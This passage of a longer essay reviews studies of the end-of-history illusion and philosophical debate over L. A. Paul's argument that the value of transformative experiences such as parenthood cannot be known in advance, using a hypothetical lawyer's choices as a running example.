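Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people about change over ten years. They recruited nearly all the participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women.

In the study of personality, 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 described themselves on a ten-item questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be "predictors", who filled it in again as they expected to in ten years, or "reporters", who filled it in as they would have done ten years earlier. The researchers measured change as the absolute difference between the two sets of answers, so becoming more outgoing and becoming less outgoing counted equally.

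The researchers compared the predictions of people of a given age with the reports of people ten years older. A 30-year-old predictor and a 40-year-old reporter both describe the decade between 30 and 40. If the researchers had compared a 30-year-old's prediction with another 30-year-old's memory, they would have been comparing change in the thirties with change in the twenties, and people may simply change less as they age. Older participants did report and predict less change. The comparison still relies on the assumption that today's 30-year-olds will change about as much as today's 40-year-olds did.

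Predictors expected less change than the older reporters remembered. The standardised coefficient for the difference was 0.14, where 0 means no difference. In a separate sample of 2,717 people who rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values, the coefficient was 0.46. The gap for values was smaller among older participants but persisted among predictors aged 50 and over.

The difference between the groups could come from bad memory rather than bad prediction. To reduce that risk, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 7,130 people about their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and the name of their best friend, which the researchers thought people would remember reliably. Reporters said whether each had been different ten years earlier, and predictors said whether each would be different ten years later. Predictors again expected less change than reporters remembered, with a coefficient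 of 0.19.

The last study measured the error in money. Of 170 people recruited online, some said what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, and the second $80. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for the chance to indulge a present taste later. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the second group knew things the first could not. They might have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it many times. A fairer test would ask the first group again after ten years.

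Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which their data could test. People think well of themselves and may not want to believe that they will change. They may also find it hard to imagine how they will change and mistake that difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

### Three coefficients

None of these studies followed the same people over time, so Quoidbach and colleagues used data from MIDUS, a survey of American adults that had measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. MIDUS used a different questionnaire from theirs, so they compared the results using an agreement coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls as they diverge.

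| Ratings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Actual, about ten years apart (MIDUS) | 0.52 |
| Present and recalled | 0.51 |
| Present and predicted | 0.65 |

Quoidbach and colleagues infer that people recall their past change accurately and underestimate their future change. The figures for recalled and predicted change come from the same questionnaire and the same kind of participant, so they support the claim that people remember more change than they expect in the future. But they cannot show whether the memories or the predictions are accurate.

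The three coefficients are hard to compare because the MIDUS participants answered on two occasions years apart, while the others gave both answers in one sitting. People's answers to a questionnaire vary a little from week to week even when the people themselves have not changed, and this lowers the agreement between two occasions. Suppose the MIDUS questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, meaning that people who had not changed would show an agreement of 0.80. A true agreement of 0.65 would then appear as about 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. On that assumption, the predictors were right about how much people change and the reporters exaggerated it. Unless we know the questionnaire's reliability, the coefficients are compatible with either reading.

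Jarrett adds that the study of values has no such check. The largest gap in the paper, which is also the most relevant to whether people can foresee their values, depends entirely on what people remember caring about a decade earlier.

### When "no change" is the best guess

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a deeper flaw, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects his score to change by 15 points over the next ten years, but he has no idea whether it will rise or fall. If a researcher asks him to predict his score in ten years, his best answer is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50. The researcher then records that he expects no change, although he expects to change by 15 points.

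In symbols, let c be a person's present score and X her uncertain future score, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Then

|E(X) − c| ≤ E|X − c|.

The left side is the change implied by a predictor's single best guess. The right side is the average size of the change she expects. Reporters give something like the right side, because each describes a change that has already happened and the researchers average the sizes of those changes. So the reporters would show more change even if every predictor knew exactly how likely each future was and every reporter had a perfect memory.

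This objection applies to the study of preferences as well as the studies of personality and values. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that each of her five favourites will be different in ten years. For each one "the same" is the better guess, so she predicts no changes, even though she expects two on average. Quoidbach and colleagues originally let people answer on a four-step scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and merged the steps for clarity. On the four-step scale, which let people express some doubt, the coefficient was 0.06, compared with 0.19 after the steps were merged. It was still statistically significant, but the drop is what one would expect if Ellenberg's objection is right.

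Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten. A person can answer "a lot" without knowing the direction, yet those looking ahead still expected less change than those looking back reported. This is the best evidence in the paper that people really expect less change than they remember. Jarrett thinks this does not fully solve the problem, because someone might answer by picturing her most likely future self and judging how familiar that self looks. Her answer would then still depend on a best guess.

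*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* reports that readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the original data sets where possible and found that most of the illusion disappeared. It argues that some bias is still plausible but unlikely to be both common and large, because people have so much evidence of past change in themselves and others.

If the lawyer is asked "How important will achievement be to you at 40?" and gives her present rating, she may be sure that it won't change, or she may have no idea whether it will. Asking how likely she thinks her rating is to rise or fall by at least two points would show which she means.

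### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed the same people over time, which the earlier studies had not done. They tracked 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for the four months around and after graduation. At the start, participants rated their personality and the ten Schwartz values and predicted their next answers. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. The graduating students also took a short general-knowledge quiz each time.

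Across all the measures, people predicted 0.72 standard deviations less absolute change than they went on to show. They also recalled less change than had occurred, by 0.51 standard deviations. The original claim depended on the difference between predicted and recalled change, which was only 0.18 standard deviations.

But random variation in people's answers would produce much of the same result. Take a student who cares about achievement exactly as much in December as she did the December before. Each time she rates it, her answer misses her true level by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of a quantity with standard deviation s is s × √(2/π), so her average apparent change is

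√2 × σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ.

With an error of one point on the nine-point scale, a person who had not changed would still seem to have changed by about 1.13 points. Her prediction is less affected because she makes it minutes after her first rating and can still see that rating, so if she expects no change she can repeat the number. When actual change is compared with predicted change, the rating error is therefore almost entirely in the actual change.

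The reliability of the questionnaires supports the same conclusion. In a separate sample, Molouki and colleagues found that people's answers two weeks apart correlated at about 0.80 on the five-item personality questionnaire and 0.92 on the ten-item one. By the formula above, people who had not changed would appear to move by about half a standard deviation on the five-item version and by less than a third on the ten-item version. The ten-item questionnaire was also the only measure that did not show the general pattern of absolute change. This is what rating error would predict if it contributed to the apparent change, though a single exception is weak evidence. The quiz has a similar weakness, because luck alone can change a score on ten multiple-choice questions.

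### Failing to foresee decline

Rating errors do not push an average up or down, since some people err upwards and others downwards. The studies' findings on directional change, which distinguish increases from decreases, are therefore more trustworthy. Molouki and colleagues counted increases in a trait or value as improvement and decreases as decline, because a separate group had said they would be pleased by increases and displeased by decreases in nearly all the traits and values. On this measure, participants predicted 0.22 standard deviations more improvement than occurred. Their memories showed no such bias on average.

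The first study's results for personality, on a scale from 0 to 100, give a sense of the sizes.

| | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who declined | +3.6 | −12.3 | 15.9 |
| Students who improved | +7.7 | +13.1 | 5.3 |

Those who declined had on average expected to improve. The students as a whole expected to gain about 5.7 points and gained about 0.3. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people expect to change, but mostly for the better, and that they underestimate how much they will change mostly because they overlook decline. The same imbalance appeared on every measure, including values.

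The imbalance is partly arithmetic. If everyone expects a small improvement, and about half improve and half decline, those who decline must have the larger errors. Rating error also puts some students who had not really changed into each group. The students' expectation that they would improve was still a mistake, though a modest one, and neither point explains it.

For values, "improvement" meant caring more about almost everything. Most people in the separate group would have been displeased to care less about achievement, whereas the lawyer hopes to care less about it. The overall pattern stayed the same when Molouki and colleagues instead used each graduating student's own opinion of what counted as an improvement. So the lawyer may still be optimistic in the same way, expecting the changes she would welcome and overlooking the possibility of becoming less patient or less generous. However,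 the students were about 22, and the study lasted a year at most.

### The dispute over life satisfaction

A longer test, by Harris and Busseri (2019) in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, also used MIDUS, but with people's own predictions. It covered 2,390 Americans who took part in all three rounds, about nine years apart. In the middle round, when their average age was 55, participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 as they were then, as they had been ten years before, and as they expected them to be ten years later. Life satisfaction is a poor measure of what people value, but the data allow a rare comparison of long-range predictions with what happened.

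Harris and Busseri found that 36% of participants had expected too little absolute change, 38% had been accurate and 26% had expected too much. People under 60 tended to expect their lives to improve more than they did, while older people expected a decline that mostly did not come. Odermatt and Stutzer cite analyses of the German panel with similar results.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson replied in 2020 with their own analysis of the same survey. They found that people had, on average, predicted less absolute change (change in either direction) than they experienced, especially from their forties to their early seventies. They argued that Harris and Busseri had missed this by concentrating on group averages. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020), Busseri and Harris answered that they had also reported results for individuals. They reproduced the finding, in which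 people predicted an average absolute change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. But when they took the direction of change into account, they found that people had, on average, expected too much improvement.

Both sides describe the data correctly. Fewer than half of people expected too little change, but they outnumbered those who expected too much. An analysis that ignores direction leaves out something important for someone planning a life. Busseri and Harris compare it to knowing that a lift is moving but not whether it is going up or down.

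Rating error could also explain the gap of 0.15 points. If changes roughly follow a bell curve, an error of about half a point in each rating would produce the whole gap, and participants could answer only in whole numbers, which adds error. Such errors could also inflate the 36% counted as having expected too little change. A man who expected no change, and whose life was just as satisfying nine years later, would be counted among them if he answered 7 instead of 8. Harris and Busseri note that this group consisted mainly of people who had expected no change, so the true share may be lower.

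The table sets out which comparisons the two problems affect.

| Comparison | Does a best guess hide expected change? | Does rating error inflate actual change? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors and older reporters, on traits and values | Yes | No, both groups answered in one sitting |
| "Changed as a person", past and future | Mostly not | No |
| Agreement in MIDUS and predicted agreement | Yes | Yes |
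| Actual and predicted absolute change, in students and in MIDUS | Yes | Yes |
| Actual and predicted directional change | No | No, errors cancel on average |

Only the comparisons of directional change both measure actual change and avoid the two problems. They show that young and middle-aged people expect too much improvement, and that old people expect too much decline in life satisfaction.

### Memory and culture

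If people everywhere found future change hard to imagine, the gap between remembered and expected change should appear in every culture. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, compared students at a British university with Chinese students at a university in Macau. In their study of values, 82 British and 135 Chinese students rated ten Schwartz values on a scale from −1 to 7, once for the present and once for either ten years earlier or ten years later. The table gives the average absolute change between the two ratings.

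| | Recalled change | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The British and Chinese students expected almost exactly the same amount of change, but the British students remembered more. The results for personality were similar. When the researchers asked directly how much the students' values had changed or would change, the British students again reported more past than future change, while the Chinese students reported equal amounts. A direct question does not require a best guess, so Ellenberg's objection cannot explain the British result.

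Guo and Spina compared British and Chinese students of about 20, so the past decade ran from about age 10 to 20 and the future one from about 20 to 30. The British students may have been right that the earlier decade changed them more. The Chinese students did not say so, which suggests that at least one group remembered or predicted its change inaccurately. We cannot tell which without ratings made ten years earlier.

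Guo and Spina think the explanation is how distant the past feels. The British students felt further from their past selves (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3), and both groups agreed that more time brings more change. A person who feels far from her past self might therefore infer that she has changed a great deal. Their analysis supports this idea only slightly. When they asked about change in the person as a whole, the British students' past and future answers differed by 1.14 points, and felt distance accounted for about 0.08 of that. In a further study covering a single year, the contribution of felt distance was not statistically significant.

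The cultural comparison weakens the view that the illusion is mainly a failure to predict future change. If the British students exaggerated how much they had changed in the past, their predictions may have been no less accurate than anyone else's.

### What people believe about others

People seem to treat themselves as exceptions when they predict change. *Forever young* (2024) found that children aged 4 to 11 accepted that they had changed but did not expect to change further. Children did not show this pattern when asked about other people. Someone who is too sure that she will stay the same might therefore make a better prediction by asking how much people like her usually change.

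People may also misjudge how much others change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) as changing less than almost all the others. The researchers estimated the real average changes from eight long-running surveys in four countries, with 166,971 participants. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations between 15 and 90, a larger net change than in life satisfaction or self-esteem.

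The participants answered on a scale from "not at all" to "a lot", which has no fixed unit, so their answers can show that they underestimated changes in personality relative to other things, but not that they expected too little change overall. They overestimated the relative change in most measures of self and identity, which included self-esteem, loneliness and life satisfaction. Across the 24 characteristics that appeared in both parts of the study, beliefs and real net changes correlated at 0.59, so people have a fair idea of what changes over a lifetime, though they judge personality less well.

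The importance of religion was the closest thing to a value in the surveys, but the 887 Americans did not rate it. Wright and colleagues added up the size of every year-to-year change in its average between ages 15 and 90. The total was 0.97 standard deviations, the smallest of 32 characteristics. Religion may be unusual among values, and a flat average could hide many people who gained or lost faith.

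### How far an individual's values move

In the Dutch panel, hedonism ratings correlated at 0.50 over one year and 0.43 over twelve, which allows a rough estimate of how much individuals change. If hardly anyone's hedonism really changed in the first year, the twelve-year correlation without rating error would be about 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86.

If scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, these figures imply that the average person's rating moved by about 0.85 standard deviations over the twelve years, but her underlying hedonism by only about 0.30. The second figure is a minimum, because any real change in the first year would raise it. Even so, the estimates suggest that someone who predicted no change in her hedonism would usually have been close, and that a researcher who compared her two ratings would have wrongly concluded that she had changed a lot.

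The lawyer's values are harder to predict. The Dutch figures describe hedonism over twelve ordinary years, and having a child might change her values much more. The Dutch and German panels also disagree about whether ambition fades with age. Her most defensible forecast would be that she will care about achievement as much as she does now or somewhat less, with a real chance of a large shift either way. She could use this forecast to decide how firmly to commit to a plan that depends on her present ambition, however much weight she gives the values she may hold at 40. The uncertainty is a reason to try a four-day week for a year, if she can do so before giving up her chance of partnership.

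## Whether the value of a new kind of experience can be known in advance

The lawyer can try a four-day week and go back to five days if she dislikes it, but she cannot try having a child in the same way. Psychologists had found by 2014 that people's forecasts of their feelings are often wrong. That year, L. A. Paul argued in her book *Transformative Experience* that choices like having a child pose a problem that better forecasting would not solve, because before some new experiences a person has no good grounds for any forecast, even one that turns out to be right.

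### Paul's argument

When people face a big decision, they usually picture each possible life and choose the one they expect to like best. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, accepts that real people can only do this roughly, but argues that a prospective parent cannot do it at all:

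1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate value for each important outcome.
2. Part of an outcome's value is its subjective value, the value of what it is like to live through it. In a decision such as whether to have a child, this part may outweigh all the others.
3. A person has to assess subjective value by imagining the outcome from the inside.
4. Nobody can imagine an experience from the inside if it is of a wholly new kind for them.
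5. Having a first child is an experience of a wholly new kind.
6. So nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child on the basis of what they think it would be like.

The conclusion also applies to a decision to stay childless, since that requires the same comparison, but not to decisions that people make on other grounds, such as wanting an heir.

Suppose staying childless is worth 6 to the lawyer, and she knows that she has a 70% chance of taking to motherhood. If taking to it would be worth 10 and not taking to it would be worth 0, having a child has an expected value of (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7, and she should have one. If the two values are 8 and −2, the expected value is 5.6 − 0.6 = 5, and she should not. To use the probabilities, she needs to know roughly how good the good outcome would be and how bad the bad one would be. Paul compares her to someone who has to value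 a lottery ticket without knowing the prize.

A woman who expects to love motherhood may turn out to be right. Paul accepts this but says she was lucky, because she could not have known in advance.

### Red, durian, vampires and children

An experience is epistemically transformative if a person learns from it what it is like and could not have learned this any other way. Paul's model is a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science can teach her about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary also could not have known whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Even if someone had told her she would feel joy, she would not have known what joy at the sight of red is like.

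The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another of Paul's examples, the durian, a fruit that people either love or despise and that is said to smell of dead rats. A newcomer cannot learn from these reports how it tastes or whether she will like it. Trying it teaches her this but does not change who she is, so the experience is only epistemically transformative. Paul thinks the same is nearly always true of trying Vegemite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, seeing colour for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative too.

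Other experiences also change a person's core preferences. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. A friend who has accepted says you would be very happy, but you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one. You would also come to care about different things. Paul holds that having a first child is an epistemic transformation for every parent and a personal one for most.

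Her argument about unknown value needs only the epistemic part. A traveller who has never tasted durian knows as little about its value as the lawyer knows about the value of motherhood, though a traveller who dislikes durian can simply stop eating it.

### Ordinary uncertainty

People choose under uncertainty all the time, and the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argues that a transformative choice is simply a very uncertain one. Villiger (2024) explains the reasoning in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the debate. In standard decision theory, people choose based on their current preferences, which they can form without looking inside themselves for the value of each outcome. Revealed preference theory treats the lawyer's decision as rational as long as her preferences are consistent.

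Paul grants that many decision theorists use their theory to evaluate choices rather than to guide deliberation. But she is concerned with the person deliberating, and Isaacs's point does little to help that person. The lawyer's preferences could be consistent whether she ranked parenthood above or below childlessness, and she wants to know which ranking to adopt.

The lawyer might do better to assign probabilities to several possible values. If she thinks motherhood is equally likely to be worth 2, 6 or 11 to her, its expected value is about 6.3, slightly more than the 6 she gives to staying childless. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can often form such estimates rationally. Paul disagrees, arguing that a prospective parent has no reasonable way to narrow down the possible values or their probabilities. If the lowest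 value were −20 instead of 2, the expected value would be −1, and on Paul's view the lawyer knows nothing that rules this out.

According to Villiger, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson treat the problem as a case of "awareness growth", in which a person discovers possible outcomes that she had never considered. This diagnosis partly supports Paul, because assigning probabilities to the outcomes she has considered does not help her with the others.

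Decision theorists also have rules for people who cannot assign probabilities. The "maximin" rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the "maximax" rule is to choose the option with the best possible outcome. Paul thinks these rules work for a diner who faces an unfamiliar menu but has eaten good and bad seafood before, but not for a first-time visitor to Australia who has to choose between marmalade and Vegemite.

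The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that the visitor could list the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul answers that the visitor would still need to know how delicious or how disgusting. She would need this to calculate an expected value, but maximin requires only a ranking. If she follows maximin and knows that disgusting Vegemite is worse than marmalade, she will have the marmalade. However, she would also have to turn down any other new experience that might be worse than a familiar one, so she would hardly ever try anything new.

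### How much the experience itself matters

Several philosophers think that other values are often enough to settle a transformative choice. Antti Kauppinen goes further. As Villiger describes his view, life choices should rest on something objectively valuable that builds on a person's past efforts and fits her commitments, and what an outcome is like is irrelevant. The lawyer might then have a child because she thinks raising one is worthwhile and fits the life she has built so far. She would not need to predict how motherhood would feel, because she would be acting on a value she already holds.

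Paul accepts that other values sometimes decide the matter. If Australia paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, she says, a visitor could rationally take the money whatever Vegemite tasted like. She thinks having a child is different because the experience might be so good or so bad that nothing else would matter. Villiger has defended her on this point.

But the Vegemite example creates a difficulty for Paul. Paul assumes that the taste could not be bad enough to outweigh a large payment, even though the visitor has never tried it. So she accepts that people can put rough limits on the value of a wholly new experience. The lawyer's limits on the value of motherhood may be far too wide to settle her choice, but then her problem looks like a severe case of ordinary uncertainty, as Isaacs says.

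### Taking other people's word for it

Suppose a mystery box is for sale for £300, and a reliable valuer who has looked inside says the contents would be worth £500 to the buyer. The buyer has a good reason to buy the box, even without knowing what it contains. Several philosophers, including Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, argue that testimony can make a transformative choice rational in a similar way. The women who forecast best at the speed-dating event also relied on testimony, though about a much smaller matter.

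Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, concedes that expert advice can supply the missing value, but writes that it does not teach anyone what the experience is like. If she told a man blind from birth that green would be his favourite colour after an operation, he would still not know what seeing green is like. So on Paul's account, a person can sometimes learn the value of a new kind of experience in advance.

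Paul still objects to choosing on that knowledge alone. The operation would probably leave the man less able to get around than he is with the skills he has built up over a lifetime, and it would change his relationships. She thinks that knowing what he would gain could help him understand why these losses were worth bearing. She also holds that an authentic choice requires understanding, so a person should not have a child merely because experts say it would make her happy. According to Villiger, the philosopher John Campbell replies that this idea of authenticity depends too much on knowing what things are like and leaves out external and impersonal considerations.

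For parenthood, it is hard to find anyone as reliable as the valuer. In her 2015 paper, Paul considers a person who sets aside her own expectations and relies on surveys. Many surveys suggested that parents with children at home were, on average, less satisfied with their lives than people without children. Other results were mixed, and one study found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. These surveys compare different people, so they do not directly show how satisfied a particular woman would have been if she had chosen otherwise.

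Paul also thinks it would be bizarre for a person to simply follow the averages. In her example, the evidence favours parenthood, and Anne has a child because of it, even though she has always thought a child would make her miserable. Someone might reply that Anne should combine the statistics with what she knows about herself. Paul answers that researchers do not yet know which psychological traits make people better off as parents, so Anne cannot tell how to adjust the average for her own case.

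Sarah Moss makes this point more exactly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her version with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural does not know that her chance is 50%, because she may belong to the second group, which Moss calls an alternative reference class. Likewise, a prospective parent may have a trait she doesn't know about that puts her in a group with very different odds. On Moss's view, she does not know her odds until she can rule this out.

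A patient deciding whether to take a drug is in much the same position as the lawyer. She cannot rule out every trait that might make the drug work differently for her, but she can reasonably go by the trial results for people of her age and sex. Moss's argument gives the lawyer a reason to doubt that she knows her odds, but it makes her choice irrational only if people must know a probability, rather than have a well-supported estimate of it, before they act on it.

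Testimony is harder to use when the experience has changed the people giving it. In the 2019 replies, Paul supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards, and says that this would not be a good reason to have one. The reports might correctly predict how a person would feel, but she would still have to decide whether that feeling should count. Sunstein and Paul extend the worry to law in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (2024), where they argue that asking whether a measure makes people better off "as judged by themselves", as policymakers sometimes do, gives no definite answer for certain decisions.

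### Building on similar experiences

Few life choices leave people as ignorant as Mary. Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, gives the example of choosing between living in Tucson and New York. A person making that choice does not know exactly what either life would be like, but she has some idea. Ismael thinks that this kind of ignorance comes in degrees and that people can reduce it by training their imagination.

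Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence about parenthood. Meena Krishnamurthy suggests that babysitting, or even raising a cat, has elements in common with parenthood. Sharadin (2015) starts from parents' circumstances. New parents usually lose sleep and money, and anyone who has been short of both can form a reasonable expectation of how that will feel. He thinks such expectations are enough for a rational choice.

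People seem to reason this way. The encyclopedia describes research by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people decide whether to try unfamiliar things. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes but never a yellow one can reasonably expect it to taste something like the others, and someone who has never eaten a grape can base a guess on other fruit.

Paul replies that looking after other people's children differs in kind from having one's own. Part of her evidence is that pregnancy and birth cause hormonal changes that babysitting does not. These changes are a good reason to think a mother's experience will contain something new, but they do not show that the new part is large enough to make everything a babysitter has learned useless as a guide to its value.

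Paul answers that Harman's earlier experiences may have been similar enough to parenthood to teach her what it is like, in which case having a child was not transformative for her. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related objection in *Transformative experiences* (2015), an exchange with Paul, that many people considering a child already have one or two, or have spent years around younger siblings, nieces and nephews. Paul agreed that second and later children are less clear cases. These answers preserve the rule that nobody can know beforehand what a wholly new kind of experience is like, but they apply it to fewer people. The rule may not apply to a woman who helped bring up her brother, and she has no obvious way to tell whether it does.

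Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting but not different in principle. In her view, someone with a good enough imagination could start from an evening with someone else's baby and build up from there to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which leave out details we could in theory have worked out. For example, hardly anyone has considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

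In her reply to Ismael, Paul agrees that people can improve their imagination, but doubts that they can improve it enough. She invites anyone who disagrees to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what fighting there was like because they have seen a graphic film about the war. The veteran would be right to object. Still, a man who has seen the film may know enough to be sure that he would rather stay at home, since he can rank the two outcomes correctly with only a partial grasp of one of them.

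Paul has since helped develop a graded version of her distinction in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024). The paper contrasts seeing red for the first time with tasting an avocado-raspberry milkshake. People who know avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can roughly imagine the combination, so it is only a new variant of a familiar kind of experience. The researchers propose measuring how epistemically transformative a new experience is by how little of a head start a learner's old knowledge gives in adapting to it.

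They tested the idea on a simulated agent that had learned to identify rectangular objects on a flat grid by moving around them. They then moved the agent either to a larger flat grid or to a world with a third dimension, where it could jump up and look down at the object. For comparison, they scrambled the knowledge of a second agent so that it was useless. The table gives the average computing time each agent needed to learn its new world.

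| New world | With old knowledge | With scrambled knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Larger flat grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |

The agent's old knowledge cut its learning time by almost nine-tenths on the larger grid and by almost nothing in three dimensions. However, being able to look down on the grid made the three-dimensional task so easy that there was little time to save. The agent's goal also stayed the same throughout. The simulation shows that old skills can fail to carry over to a new kind of experience, but not that someone with those skills could not estimate how good or bad the experience would be.

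The researchers also asked 50 people to imagine being a circle in a flat world. On average, participants thought the three-dimensional world would be harder to imagine and describe than the larger flat one, and would change their behaviour more. The result was weakest for imagination, the ability on which Paul's argument depends.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like. A traveller who cannot judge whether she would like durian can still judge whether she wants to find out. Paul calls the value of this discovery revelatory value, and it does not depend on whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. The lawyer would ask herself whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become. If she would rather keep her present life, Paul thinks she can rationally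 decide against having a child, even if she would be happier with one.

Villiger reports that this proposal won little support. Paul argues that the unknown subjective value of an experience might outweigh all the other values at stake, and critics see no reason why it could not also outweigh revelatory value, the value of finding out what the experience is like. For example, someone may be curious about what a broken leg feels like, but the pain gives her a much stronger reason not to find out.

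It is also unclear what sort of value the discovery has. If the value lies in what the discovery feels like, it is subjective, and on Paul's argument a person cannot know it before making the discovery. If it lies in having a wider range of experience, it is one of the other values, which Paul thinks are not enough to settle such a choice.

The proposal also does not help someone choosing between two new lives. Having a child and emigrating to a country with a very different culture would both satisfy the lawyer's curiosity. In her 2019 replies, Paul says that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but she does not say how to compare the two discoveries. Agnes Callard, one of the proposal's critics, offers her account of aspiration instead.

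Some philosophers accept that people cannot foresee transformative experiences and ask how to live with that. Marcus Arvan recommends building resilience. Villiger recommends optimism, because people who expect to feel good during an experience tend to feel better when it comes. If he is right, some forecasts come true partly because people made them. For example, a mother who correctly predicted that she would be happy may be happy partly because she predicted it.

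### Forecasts of familiar and transformative events

If people cannot imagine transformative experiences, they might forecast their feelings about them less accurately than for familiar ones. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this using the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected. They compared experiences they classed as both epistemically and personally transformative with experiences they classed as neither. They excluded studies that did not fit either group, as well as those that asked about particular emotions rather than general happiness. Of the remaining 48 studies, four concerned transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 concerned non-transformative ones, with 4,104 participants.

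The average error was 0.706 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.697 for the others. Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limits at ±0.24, the smallest effect they had found that psychologists treat as clinically relevant, and the difference fell well within those limits. They conclude that being transformative does not make an experience harder to forecast.

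An error of 0.7 standard deviations is large, so the result gives the lawyer little reason to trust her forecast. In a poster about the study, Mathony and Messerli suggest that familiarity did not help because the same biases may distort both kinds of forecast and because people may remember familiar experiences inaccurately.

The evidence for equivalence is also weaker than the test suggests. The test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, so it must treat each participant, rather than each of the 48 studies, as an independent observation. But participants in the same study usually predicted the same sort of event and answered the same questions. The four studies of transformative experiences therefore provide closer to four independent observations than 926.

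The limits of ±0.24 correspond to about ±0.10 on the scale of the errors, which implies that the errors had a standard deviation between studies of about 0.42. If the four studies varied that much, their average would have a standard error of 0.42 / √4 = 0.21. That is about twice the limit of 0.10, so four such studies could not show that the two kinds of forecast were equivalent, however close their averages were.

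The two groups of events may also differ in ways unrelated to transformation. Mathony and Messerli assume there are no such systematic differences, but their examples are a serious disease and a football game. A serious disease usually lasts longer and matters more than a football game, and either difference could make forecasts more or less accurate and so hide an effect of novelty.

It is also doubtful whether these studies measure what Paul's premise is about. Mathony and Messerli treat happiness ratings as a measure of subjective value. They point out that Paul links the two when she discusses parenthood, although she denies that pleasure is all that makes an experience valuable. The novelist Zadie Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that her child gives her little pleasure but a joy that mixes terror, pain and delight. A parent like Smith might report average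 happiness and still think that nothing in her life was more valuable than having a child.

Mathony and Messerli's focus on general happiness creates another problem, because Levine and colleagues found that people often misread questions about general happiness as being about the event. If much of the measured error comes from this misreading, the two groups could score alike even if one was better at imagining what was coming. Mathony and Messerli reply that they only compare the two groups, and that the comparison does not depend on whether the bias is real. This reply works if the misreading affects both groups equally, but they do not show that it does.

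The studies also compare averages, in which individual errors can cancel out, while Paul's premise is about what an individual can know. She could accept that many individual forecasts of transformative experiences are accurate and attribute this to luck. But luck would be a poor explanation if people repeatedly forecast such experiences as accurately as familiar ones.

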